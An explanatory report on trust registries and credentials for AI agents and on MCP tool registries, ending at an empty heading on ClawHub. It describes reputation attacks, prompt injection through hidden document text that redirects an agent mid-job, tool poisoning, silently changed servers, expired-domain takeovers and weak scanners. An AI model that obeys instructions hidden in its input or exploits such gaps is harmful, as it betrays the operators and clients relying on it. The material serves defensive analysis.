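# Reputation registries and trust layers for autonomous AI agents

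## What is a trust registry for AI agents, and what can go wrong with one?

A trust registry for AI agents is a shared list in which a person or a program can look up an unfamiliar agent before relying on it. Each entry ties an identifier to facts about the agent, such as who runs it, which jobs it has done and how its clients rated them. Since 2024, companies, standards groups and researchers have proposed many such registries, along with credentials, independent checks and deposits that serve some of the same purposes. Together, these are usually called a trust layer.

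An agent here is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions with little human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gains or loses by what it does. An organisation that operates every agent in a system can govern them all directly and has little use for a reputation score. Reid and colleagues contrast this with open environments, where agents deal with unknown counterparts over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

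Suppose a Korean manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a 40-page safety manual translated into Portuguese by the evening. It finds a translation agent that charges 30 dollars, but the two have never dealt with each other. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to hire it based only on an identifier, which is a long string of characters, and a track record of 212 ratings that average 97 out of 100. Nobody at the manufacturer reads Portuguese, so a wrong voltage in the manual could go unnoticed for months.

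People are unlikely to review each such decision at the prices agents pay. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites one marketplace where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each.

Whether 97 is good enough also depends on the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold a client sets for a task. The same translator might meet the threshold for a restaurant menu but not for the safety manual. In either case, the average is informative only if translating well was the easiest way to earn it.

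### The protocols underneath

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation compares to a USB-C port, is a standard way for AI applications to connect to files, databases, search engines and other tools. A program that offers tools in this way is called an MCP server. The translation agent might use one to look up technical terms.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* presents it as a common language that lets agents from different vendors discover each other's capabilities and manage a joint task without access to each other's internal state. Each agent advertises itself through an agent card, a short file with its identity, skills and contact details. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation says that a routing agent reads the skills entry when it decides where to send work, and compares the examples in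 that entry to product copy.

x402 handles payments. According to *The Trust Fabric* (2025), it is named after HTTP status code 402, a code for payments that was forgotten for years. A server answers an agent's request with that code and a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes settlement as part of the ordinary web request and response, so the two sides don't need an existing account with each other.

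Payments of this kind commonly run over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and that takes new entries without deleting old ones. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that applies the same rules to every caller. Whoever adds an entry pays a transaction fee, often called gas, to the operators of the computers that maintain the ledger. In a reputation system, this fee may be the only cost of posting a false rating.

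None of this solves the purchasing agent's problem. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares five protocols by the question each one addresses. In that comparison, MCP covers what an agent can do, and A2A covers which agent handles a task. Only ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent records on the Ethereum blockchain, covers which agents can be trusted.

### Four things a trust layer can supply

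The purchasing agent could need information about who the translator is, what it has done, whether anyone checked the work, and what it stands to lose by cheating. A design that provides one of these may provide none of the others.

Identity is the most basic requirement, and many deployments handle it badly. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports a Gravitee survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46 percent still authenticated agents with shared API keys, secret strings that let anyone who copies them impersonate the agent. A verifiable credential is stronger because an issuer digitally signs a statement about the agent, and anyone can check the signature against the issuer's public key. The purchasing agent might learn from such a credential that a named company in Lisbon is responsible for the translator, but not how good the translator's Portuguese is.

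For that it would turn to the track record, a set of feedback records that each store one client's rating. Methods for turning such records into a score are much older than language models. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, trace the formal study of trust between programs back to at least the 1990s and cite the Beta reputation system of 2002 as an example. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, that system estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good as (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Eight good jobs and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. The formula assumes that every outcome is genuine and equally relevant to the next job, and many of the problems with a registry arise when that assumption is false.

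A validator, a third party that examines an agent's work and records a verdict, does not have to rely on clients' opinions. It could run the translation again and compare the results, or insert a passage whose correct translation it already knows. Cryptography and secure hardware can supply other evidence, for instance that a particular program produced the output. Hu and Rong caution that such proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment, since an agent can prove that it followed its policy exactly even if the policy was harmful.

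The last item is the penalty. A stake is money that an agent or validator deposits and can lose for misconduct, and slashing is the act of taking it. If the translator's operator has put up 500 dollars, risking it on a careless 30-dollar translation looks like a poor bargain, provided that someone can prove the fault. Hu and Rong note that a deposit also does little against an attacker who would gain more than the deposit is worth, or one who wants to do damage and is willing to pay for it.

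Hu and Rong themselves divide trust between agents into six kinds. The table sets them against the four items above.

| Kind of trust | What the client relies on | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description, such as an A2A agent card | Who the agent is, unverified |
| Brief | A credential signed by an issuer | Who the agent is, and sometimes what it is qualified to do |
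| Reputation | Ratings and other history from earlier clients | What the agent has done |
| Proof | Signatures, reports from secure hardware, cryptographic proofs | Mainly whether the work was checked |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | What it loses by cheating |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can reach or do | None of the four |

These categories overlap in places. A signature is a form of proof but also helps establish identity. Reputation works partly as a stake because an operator with a valuable record has something to lose, as Hu and Rong also argue. Constraint falls outside the scheme because it limits the damage whatever the agent's identity. For example, the manufacturer could send the translator only the manual, with no access to the manufacturer's other files and no authority to charge more than 30 dollars.

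Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind is enough. They would accept self-descriptions and credentials for harmless lookups, ask for small refundable deposits where a payment is reversible, and require proof and a substantial stake before a consequential action. They would let reputation rank the candidates for a consequential job, but never replace the proof. They base these conclusions on the design of the protocols rather than on measurements of their use, which were scarce in 2025.

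Some systems already combine several of the parts. Kroehl, who works for the vendor, describes MolTrust, which gives each agent an identifier and a credential that lists its permissions. Both sides sign a record of each interaction, and the registry computes a score from these records. One sample credential lets a shopping agent place at most 20 orders an hour, only during the day, and only with counterparties that score at least 60. Such a rule is convenient for the operator, but it also gives every seller a definite score to reach by whatever means is easiest. A single organisation still runs the registry that computes MolTrust's scores.

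### How a good record can mislead

The translator's 212 ratings could be false. They could also be true and describe a different owner, a different model, or a period of good behaviour that is about to end. Seven attacks come up repeatedly in the literature on agent registries:

- In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to pass as many independent parties. The translator's operator opens 200 client accounts and gives the translator top marks from each.
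- Wash trading means paying or hiring oneself through several accounts to create a false history of business. The operator's accounts buy 200 translations, and the money returns to the operator each time.
- Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. After a dozen complaints the translator vanishes, and the next morning the same service is back with a fresh identifier.
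- In identity resale, an operator sells an agent's identity together with the reputation attached to it. A careful operator earns the 212 ratings and sells them to someone who has never run a translation service.
- Model swapping is changing the AI model behind an identity without telling those who rely on its record. The operator earned the ratings with an expensive model and now runs a cheap one.
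- An operator who builds and then betrays behaves well until the reputation attracts enough value to be worth stealing, and then cheats. The translator delivers hundreds of menus, takes a large advance for a year's worth of manuals and sends nothing.
- In collusion with a validator, the party that is supposed to check the work is in on the fraud. The validator passes every translation unread and takes a share of the fee.

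In the first attack, adding 90 invented good ratings to the agent with eight good jobs and two bad ones raises its Beta score from 0.75 to 99/102, or 0.97. The two real complaints then have almost no effect on the score. Any plain average behaves in much the same way. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges in its security notes that Sybil attacks remain possible, and it makes the ratings public in the expectation that other services will learn to rate the raters. Wash trading is harder to recognise because each rating has a real payment behind it.

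Whitewashing and betrayal don't require forged entries. A registry can store every rating accurately and still fail to warn the purchasing agent, either because the bad ratings belong to an abandoned identifier or because the purchasing agent will be the first to leave one. Hu and Rong call betrayal "reputation milking", and describe a version for staked agents in which the operator behaves well through many small transactions and then defects on a large one. To guard against resale and model swapping, they recommend that clients reassess an agent from a fresh baseline whenever its owner or model weights change. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the client can find out about the change.

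Even honest ratings can mislead clients in two ways. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent can raise its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. If all 212 ratings came from restaurant menus, the average is a poor guide to how well the agent handles safety manuals. A hidden line of text in a document can also redirect an honest operator's agent in the middle of a job, because language models tend to follow instructions they find in their input. Hu and Rong observe that this could make an agent with a good reputation act out of character. Its past ratings would give little warning unless earlier clients had sent it similar documents.

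### Proposals from 2024 to late 2026

Protocols for connecting agents came first. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025 (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*). In March 2025, Cisco released AGNTCY, a set of open-source components for agent discovery, identity and messaging, which the Linux Foundation took over in July (Linux Foundation, 2025). *The Trust Fabric* appeared that month, with a design that adds identity, reputation and verification to agent payments. The draft of ERC-8004 followed in August. Also in 2025, Google, PayPal and others introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which attaches to each purchase a signed record of what the user authorised. Visa and Mastercard also have payment schemes for agents.

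In 2026 governments and standards bodies joined in. Singapore's January framework for agentic AI calls for each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a trail of who authorised its actions, and the US standards institute NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February, according to Kroehl. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January, according to Xiong and colleagues, and MolTrust has run since March. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced DNS-AID, a way to publish and find agents through the internet's existing domain name system. In July the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a focus group in Geneva on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*.

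A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August, according to Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)*. Later that month the Linux Foundation welcomed TRACE, a specification for evidence from secure hardware about what an agent ran. In October a company named Proof launched x401, which lets a website ask an agent to prove whom it represents and what that person approved. The launch came a few weeks after Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse from its marketplace, according to PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*.

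Most of the 2026 proposals concern identity and authorisation. Far fewer deal with ratings, checks on work or penalties, which are the parts that bear on whether the translation will be any good. The Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November with the support of eleven organisations, is a clear example of a proposal about identity. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains that an operator first proves that it controls a domain name, and each version of its agent then gets a name under that domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log. A client can check that the registration exists, that no one has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key. The client must still decide what the agent may do.

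## What does a credential prove about an agent?

The translation agent from the earlier example has never dealt with the Korean manufacturer's purchasing agent either. Before it starts on a 40-page manual, it needs some evidence that the purchasing agent is authorised to spend the manufacturer's money. Suppose the manufacturer has given its agent a credential with the statement "this agent may spend up to 200 dollars for this company".

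### One credential, from issue to revocation

The agent first needs an identifier. Its software generates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public one that anyone can use to check those signatures. The operator then publishes a decentralised identifier (DID), a string such as did:web:maker.example:buyer. Anyone who looks up the string gets a short file containing the public key. No single organisation issues these identifiers. The file can be stored on a website, a blockchain or a registry, and the second part of the string shows which.

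The manufacturer also has a DID and keys. To issue the credential, it writes out the spending permission, names the agent's DID as the holder, adds an expiry date and a web address for revocation, and signs it all with its private key. Kroehl's sample credential for MolTrust has the same parts. A bank issues it, the permission lasts three months, and the agent may not pass the permission on.

A credential is only a file, so anyone who sees it can copy it. The translator therefore sends the purchasing agent a fresh random number, which the agent signs and returns along with the credential. The translator then makes four checks:

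1. It looks up the manufacturer's public key and confirms that the manufacturer signed the credential and nobody has altered it since.
2. It looks up the agent's public key and confirms that the sender signed the random number with the matching private key. A copied file fails here.
3. It compares the date and the price with the terms. The job costs 30 dollars, which is within the limit.
4. It visits the revocation address to see whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the permission.

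The manufacturer revokes the credential by changing its entry at that address. A common format stores the status of thousands of credentials in one list of zeros and ones, and the issuer revokes a credential by flipping its digit. Verifiers download the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent they were checking. A verifier also needs a rule for when the address is offline. Kroehl's system refuses the transaction, which is safer, but an outage at the issuer can then block legitimate transactions.

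The 200-dollar limit doesn't cap total spending, because the file doesn't record what the agent has already spent. The agent could show it to ten sellers and spend 200 dollars with each. Kroehl's sample also caps only single transactions. It allows 20 orders an hour from 8 am to 8 pm, so with a 200-dollar cap, an agent could still spend 48,000 dollars in a day. Limiting the total requires someone, such as the bank that makes the payments, to keep a running count.

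### Who issues and who can revoke

The main identity proposals differ mostly in who signs the credential. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. The company that deploys the system would attach information to the ID, such as safety certifications or whom to contact after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) instead extends the protocols behind ordinary web logins so that a user signs a token that names an agent and limits what it may do.

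Other schemes rely on the operator's own claims. An operator can sign its A2A agent card, which shows that nobody has changed the description since, but not that it was true. NANDA, a project that began at MIT, has an index that points to a signed file of facts about each agent, and outside parties can sign some of those claims. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the kind of company directory that already holds staff accounts. Kroehl notes that it covers identity within a single enterprise, so it is of little help to outsiders.

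The Agent Name Service (ANS) and DNSid both build on domain names. In the original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority checks each application, asks a certificate authority to issue the certificate, and handles renewal and revocation. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) uses two certificates, one for the server and one for the particular version of the agent. AGNTCY's directory can now check an agent's ANS identity, according to It's FOSS, but other platforms have to add the check themselves. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, holds three of the five seats on the first ANS steering committee. After an election due within 12 months, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

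Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that carry internet traffic, joined the DNSid project in July 2026 as an adviser to Innovation Labs (2026), then a division of the domain registry operator Identity Digital. The division became a separate company, Known, in September. As of 2 December, the DNSid specification was still one author's draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had not adopted as a standard, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

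The draft *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes a record in the internet's domain name system that points to an agent's keys, current status and history. The domain's owner signs the record and can revoke the identity. The agent's own key must countersign when the identity is issued, so an owner can't claim somebody else's agent. The history matters most after something has gone wrong. If an agent signs a financial report in March and its operator retires it in April, an auditor can still find out in December who was responsible for the agent.

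Payment and identity firms call their version "know your agent". Vouched took its framework, KYA-OS, to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF). The framework's basic level uses existing login identifiers. According to DIF, the second level adds full DID checks, delegation by credential and revocation. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, formed a working group on agent authentication in April 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the alliance's payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is starting from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what a user approved. In September, FIDO's chief executive still described the main pieces as work to be done, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

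| Scheme | Who issues | What it asserts | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | The deployer | Which instance this is, and facts about the system | The deployer, by implication |
| Authenticated delegation | The user, with a login provider | Who delegated which powers | The user |
| Signed A2A card | The operator | The operator's own description of the agent | The operator, by replacing the card or key |
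| ANS, also used in AGNTCY's directory | A registration authority and certificate authorities | Control of a domain, and the agent's version | The registration authority |
| NANDA | The operator and outside parties | A file of separate claims | Whoever signed the claim |
| Entra Agent ID | The company that uses the directory | The agent's place in that company | The company's administrators |
| KYA-OS | The person or firm that delegates | Who is behind the agent and what it may do | The delegating party, from the second level up |
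| FIDO's planned standards | The user | What the user approved | The user |
| DNSid | The owner of a domain | Who is accountable for the agent | The owner of the domain |

### What the checks leave out

Nothing in the third column would help the manufacturer judge the translator's Portuguese. Ihsanullah states that DNSid does not determine whether the accountable party is trustworthy or reputable. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents from the logs of registration authorities, gives the example of a payment agent that has verified an invoicing agent's domain, certificate and log entry. Those three checks do not settle whether to trust the invoicing agent with 50,000 dollars.

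GoDaddy's basic "ANS-verified" badge confirms control of a domain, and extended verification adds the identity of the organisation. GoDaddy promotes the badge as a quick way to distinguish vetted agents from potentially malicious ones, but a swindler can own a domain as easily as anyone else. The Linux Foundation announced in June that ANS would also let users verify an agent's permissions and whether its code and operational history were unchanged. In November, the website It's FOSS described a narrower service that covers only who the agent is.

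An agent can show a valid passkey even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent, the technology chief of the identity company iProov said at a FIDO conference in autumn 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. AP2 and Verifiable Intent try to close this gap. Their records could show that the manufacturer wanted a Portuguese manual for at most 200 dollars, but the records would be just as valid if the translation were terrible.

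An issuer can sign a statement about an agent's competence. For example, a translators' association might test the agent and certify the result. The signature would prove that the association made the statement, but the statement's reliability would depend on how good the test was and whether the operator still runs the same model. Hardware attestation can help check the model, since it shows which code a secure processor loaded.

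### Tying every agent to a person or firm

Credentials help a reputation system more when each one can be traced to a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. In the earlier Beta example, 90 invented ratings raised a score from 0.75 to 0.97. If the registry counts all accounts of one principal as a single client, those 90 ratings become one and the score rises only to 10/13, or 0.77. Whitewashing also becomes harder. Kroehl's registry attaches violations to the principal, so they carry over when the principal registers a new agent.

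Both benefits depend on principals being hard to create in bulk, and requiring a domain name does little to ensure that. DNSid lets an agent's own domain serve as its accountable party. Ihsanullah also considers accountability and pseudonymity strongest when each agent has a separate domain, which would suit a registry operator's business. Someone with 200 domains could then pass 200 checks and appear to clients under 200 unrelated names. At ten dollars a domain, this Sybil attack would cost 2,000 dollars instead of almost nothing. That might deter someone selling 30-dollar translations, but not someone after a large advance. Verified companies make better principals, although one person can set up several companies or pay others to lend their names.

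To protect privacy, DNSid shows casual observers only an agent's domain name, and finding the person behind it may require a registrar, a registry or a court. After the IETF's San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identification means for the people agents act for. Someone whose agent books clinic appointments and orders medicine has good reason not to want the same permanent identifier on both. But separate names that prevent a clinic and a pharmacy from comparing records also prevent a registry from noticing that 200 satisfied clients are the same person. Ihsanullah warns that even with separate names, lookups can reveal which agents deal with each other, and a public log can reveal timing.

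Requiring credentials also makes entry less open. A hobbyist may have no company or domain, and an identity check costs more than a 30-cent transaction can cover. Under DNSid, a platform that hosts agents for its users becomes the accountable party for all of them. This lets the hobbyist in, but thousands of people then appear in the registry as one principal. Counting one rating per principal would discard nearly all of their honest ratings, while counting each agent's rating would leave the registry relying on the platform to keep out fakes.

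### Can a registry do without a trusted operator?

Someone still has to apply the rules for admitting or excluding agents. Kroehl worries that a marketplace owner can do this in secret, and proposes that outsiders be able to repeat the decision. In the MolTrust design, an evaluator compares a proposed action with the agent's credential and signs a verdict that anyone can recompute.

The more ambitious part is the Combined Evidence Protocol. It tests whether enough independent parties rely on a shared set of rules for the evidence to carry weight across a network. Five conditions must hold at once. The values here are Kroehl's targets for live use:

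- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were published, with no valid veto.
- At least 101 parties have passed a filter against Sybil attacks.
- They fall into at least four independent clusters.
- No party holds more than 10 percent of the voting weight.
- No cluster holds more than 33 percent.

The registry publishes the underlying data and puts a digital fingerprint of them on several blockchains. Anyone can download the data, compare the fingerprint and run the calculation, so they don't need to trust whoever announces the result. These checks don't show that the data were true, and repeating the calculation on false data gives the same false answer. The five conditions also concern the parties that rely on the rules. Whether a marketplace treated a particular agent fairly depends on the separate signed verdicts.

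The test for independence looks easy to evade. It links two members if the overlap between their sets of endorsers reaches 0.8. On the usual Jaccard measure, overlap is the number of shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers. Two members with ten endorsers each therefore count as linked if they share nine (9/11, or 0.82) but as separate if they share eight (8/12, or 0.67). An attacker who controls the endorsers can stay below the threshold by slightly varying who endorses each member.

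MolTrust also penalises agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three areas of business, and it requires two different keys to sign each record of an interaction. As Kroehl argues, the two-key rule forces a forger to steal a key if the forger wants to invent a deal with somebody else's agent. But an operator who owns both agents can generate both keys for free. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds under attack. In June 2026, the registry held only dozens of agents, one company ran it, and parts that the protocol needs for live use did not yet exist.

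### Careless issuers and stolen keys

A valid signature doesn't show how thoroughly the issuer did its checks, or whether it did any. The translator therefore needs a list of issuers it accepts, and someone has to decide who belongs on it. Even careful issuers can make mistakes, because they often rely on identity documents, which have known problems with fraud, as Biometric Update reports. The public log in ANS helps a little, because a company can find certificates that someone else obtained under its domain, but only if it searches the log.

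A thief who copies the purchasing agent's private key and credential passes all four of the translator's checks. At 20 orders an hour and $200 an order, the manufacturer could lose $4,000 for every hour it fails to notice the theft. Careless handling makes such thefts more likely, and Biometric Update reports that NIST has seen people share too many of their credentials with their agents.

DNSid limits the damage from a stolen agent key by giving the domain owner a separate key that the agent never holds. A thief with the agent's key could approve a replacement key and take over the identity, but the owner can still revoke the identity. Clients may keep accepting it until they next check its status. Ihsanullah advises them to be suspicious of anything the agent signed during the suspected theft.

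The draft has no method yet for continuing the same identity after a reported theft, so the owner has to register the agent as a new one. An honest translator could lose 212 good ratings as a result, while a bad one could escape its complaints by reporting a theft that never happened. To prevent both, the registry would have to carry the old record over to the next agent the same owner registers.

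## What does a listing in a tool registry prove?

The translation agent also depends on tools that other people run. Suppose it looks up technical terms through an MCP server called Glossary, written by a developer named Maria. If Glossary returns the Portuguese for "earth wire" when the manual has "live wire", the mistake goes into the translated manual and the translator gets the bad rating. A dishonest server could also keep a copy of the text or, if it runs on the translator's computer, steal passwords. Before connecting, the translator can look Glossary up in a registry.

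The main tool registry is the official MCP Registry, which is supported by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and a directory called PulseMCP. Its earliest entries date from September 2025. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole list in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers. At the end of November the registry was still in preview, and the Model Context Protocol documentation carried a warning that its data might be reset. The registry's charter (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives no date for general availability.

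### How a server gets onto the list

The registry stores descriptions of servers but not their code. Maria first puts her program on a package registry such as npm or PyPI, which host JavaScript and Python software. She then writes a short file called server.json with the server's name, a description, the location of the package and the commands that start the server.

The name has to match a GitHub account or a domain that she controls. She can prove this in three ways:

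- **GitHub:** She logs in as maria and may then use any name that begins with io.github.maria/. Only an organisation's owners can publish under the organisation's name.
- **DNS:** She puts a public key in the records of her domain, glossary.example, and signs a timestamp with the matching private key. Her server names then begin with example.glossary/.
- **HTTP:** She does the same, but puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on her website.

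The registry next checks that Maria controls the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain a field with the same server name as server.json, and a PyPI package must have the name in its README file. Only someone who can edit the package can add this text, so a stranger can't list her package as their own. The stranger can still copy her code into a new package, add a few lines that steal passwords, and list that.

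Remote servers run on the publisher's computers, so there may be no package to check. The entry just contains a web address, and the registry does not verify that the publisher controls it. Anyone could list Maria's address under their own name. The Model Context Protocol documentation therefore warns against assuming that two entries with the same address have the same owner or that the shared address implies endorsement.

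A listing proves that someone controlled a GitHub account or a domain when they published the entry. If the entry has a package, the listing also proves that they could edit that package at the time. It does not show what the code does. GitHub accounts are free, so a fraudster pays no more for a listing than Maria does.

### Moderation and subregistries

The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. They leave up servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, its entry usually remains available with the status "deleted", and services that copied the entry have to act on the change themselves.

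Those services are called subregistries. A public one, such as a marketplace inside a coding app, might copy the official list every hour, drop some entries and add user ratings. A company can run a private one listing only the servers its staff may use. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, apps should read these filtered lists rather than the official one. The maintainers also leave security scanning to the subregistries and to package registries such as npm.

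How much a subregistry listing proves therefore depends on who runs it. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first and then email GitHub to request inclusion, which at least gives GitHub a chance to refuse. OX Security reported in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (October 2026) that it had found no review in the most popular marketplaces. The company sells security software, and the article also promotes its webinar.

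### Changes behind an unchanged name

Even a careful review of Glossary applies only to the version reviewed. Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and web addresses in successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one version. Of these servers, 51.1 percent had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6 percent had made a "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

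Many of the silent changes are probably harmless. Descriptions changed for 36.4 percent of servers, and these changes could be as minor as a corrected typo. A more worrying change affected 370 servers, or 4.2 percent, which kept their name while their web address moved to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine hosting changes, but users who had already installed the servers got no notice, and neither they nor the registry could tell a routine move from a takeover.

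Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan concludes that a review done at installation was typically out of date the same day. This seems too strong, because many users install a server well after its first day, when its author has already fixed the early mistakes. But the median gap between later changes was also only one day.

These figures also omit what the tools do, which matters most to the translator. The registry does not store tool definitions, so Glossary's entry could stay the same even if its lookup tool began to request the whole manual instead of one word. Old package versions can reveal some of these changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents handle changing servers, collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. An author can also attract users with harmless versions and then release a harmful one, as the publisher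 of the email tool postmark-mcp did in 2025.

A server can change hands without its author's knowledge if a domain lapses. OX Security collected 15,465 listings from five registries, which pointed to 5,095 different hostnames. About 2.3 percent of the hostnames no longer worked, and six (about 0.1 percent) were on expired domains that anyone could register for 4 to 12 dollars a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server. If the original publisher had used DNS to prove its name in the official registry, the new owner could pass the same check and publish an update under that name. Such domains are rare, but an attacker who finds one could reach the server's existing users without having to earn their trust.

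Many servers don't stay online long enough to earn much trust. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026 and found 640 working servers on the public internet. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6 percent) did not respond three days later, though some may have been offline only briefly.

Padilla also sent test requests to 414 of the servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to their developers. One let an outsider insert commands into a server's database queries. Of the tested servers, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant limited access, but some of these used other kinds of keys, so not all were open to anyone. In the 21 July scan, 106 of the 464 servers offered tools that anyone could call without a credential. Open access might be fine for a public glossary, but not for a server that can read a company's files.

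### What pinning and signing stop

One defence against unwanted changes is to pin a server, which means telling the client to run one exact version. But most programs rely on dozens of smaller packages, called dependencies, which can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that Corelight, a security company, pinned a server in its lab to one release and left the settings alone, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies.

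The server's developers had supplied a lock file, a list of the exact version and digital fingerprint of every dependency. The program that launched the server did not use this file and fetched dependencies afresh whenever it rebuilt the environment. As a result, 23 of the server's 69 packages changed, including the one that handled cryptography. Corelight then checked 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that 23 of them, installed as recommended, would also fetch dependencies afresh, either at each launch or at each installation or build.

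An attacker who takes over one dependency can therefore reach users who pinned the server itself. In June 2026 a worm infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. A malicious release may be available for only a few hours, but one of Corelight's servers started 162 times in a week. Most launches reused files already on the computer, but the computer still built a new copy every couple of days.

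Pinning works if it covers everything. Corelight installed five servers from lock files, turned off update checks and started them 457 times over two weeks. Each server's packages matched the original list every time. But the user also misses security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Someone has to keep reviewing and updating the list, and a person who runs a 30-dollar translation service may not bother.

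A user also cannot pin the code of a remote server, since it runs on someone else's computer. Kraishan suggests that clients remember the host they first connected to and warn the user if it changes. This would have detected the 370 moves in the census, but not new code at the same address.

If Maria signs each release, users who check the signature will notice if someone has tampered with a copy on a download site. Like credentials, signing doesn't help if Maria turns dishonest or a thief has her key. The second risk is considerable because many servers depend on one person. SecurityBrief UK reports a study by the vendor Island in which 84 percent of packages with a known number of maintainers listed only one. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would help, but most of these projects don't have one.

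A signature on the published code may be irrelevant for a remote server. OX Security notes that the server can run an entirely different program from the one in its public repository.

### How reliable are the scanners?

A scanner inspects the code or the tool descriptions for signs of danger, so it should be more informative than a check of names. The largest test so far suggests that current scanners are poor at detecting danger. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 different servers and used a team of AI agents to get more than 37,000 of them running. Existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

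A warning that applies to nearly every server carries very little information. Even if the scanners had caught every dangerous server, a server with a warning would be only 1 / 0.9689, or 1.03, times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. Refusing every server with a warning would leave the translator with almost none, and ignoring the warnings would make the scan pointless.

Kraishan's own scanner was more selective and flagged 15.2 percent of the 14,353 servers whose code was available. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56 percent correct. The scanner was right 39 times out of 42 about dependencies without a fixed version, which are easy to recognise from the text. It was right only 7 times out of 42 about command injection, where an outsider's input can end up running as a command. Spotting that requires following how the program uses the input. After correcting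 for such errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6 percent of servers have a serious weakness, mostly because they are open to the network without a login.

Kraishan's scanner found no server whose tool descriptions contained hidden instructions to the AI model, an attack called tool poisoning that appears in many demonstrations. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning, but it also counted tools whose definitions changed between two requests. Kraishan's result rules out a measurable rate of obvious cases, though the scanner could have missed a reworded instruction.

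The false alarms arise partly because honest tools often behave like malicious ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of instructions for research agents, whose maintainers publish their own scan results. In the paper, 28 of 34 critical findings came from three rules that flag packages that read a stored setting and also contact the internet. Password-stealing software does this, but so does any tool that reads its own access key and then calls its own service.

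Scanners also miss attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on 1,907 sessions, some of which used servers the researchers had tampered with. The scanner ran offline and searched the tool lists for suspicious patterns. It flagged 15.9 percent of the tampered sessions and 16.3 percent of the others, so it did no better than chance. It couldn't detect changes in the code behind a tool, and it missed instructions in unfamiliar wording. The researchers had a reason to choose a hard test, because they were comparing the scanner with their own detectors, but a competent attacker would also choose attacks that are hard to detect.

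### Malicious skills on ClawHub

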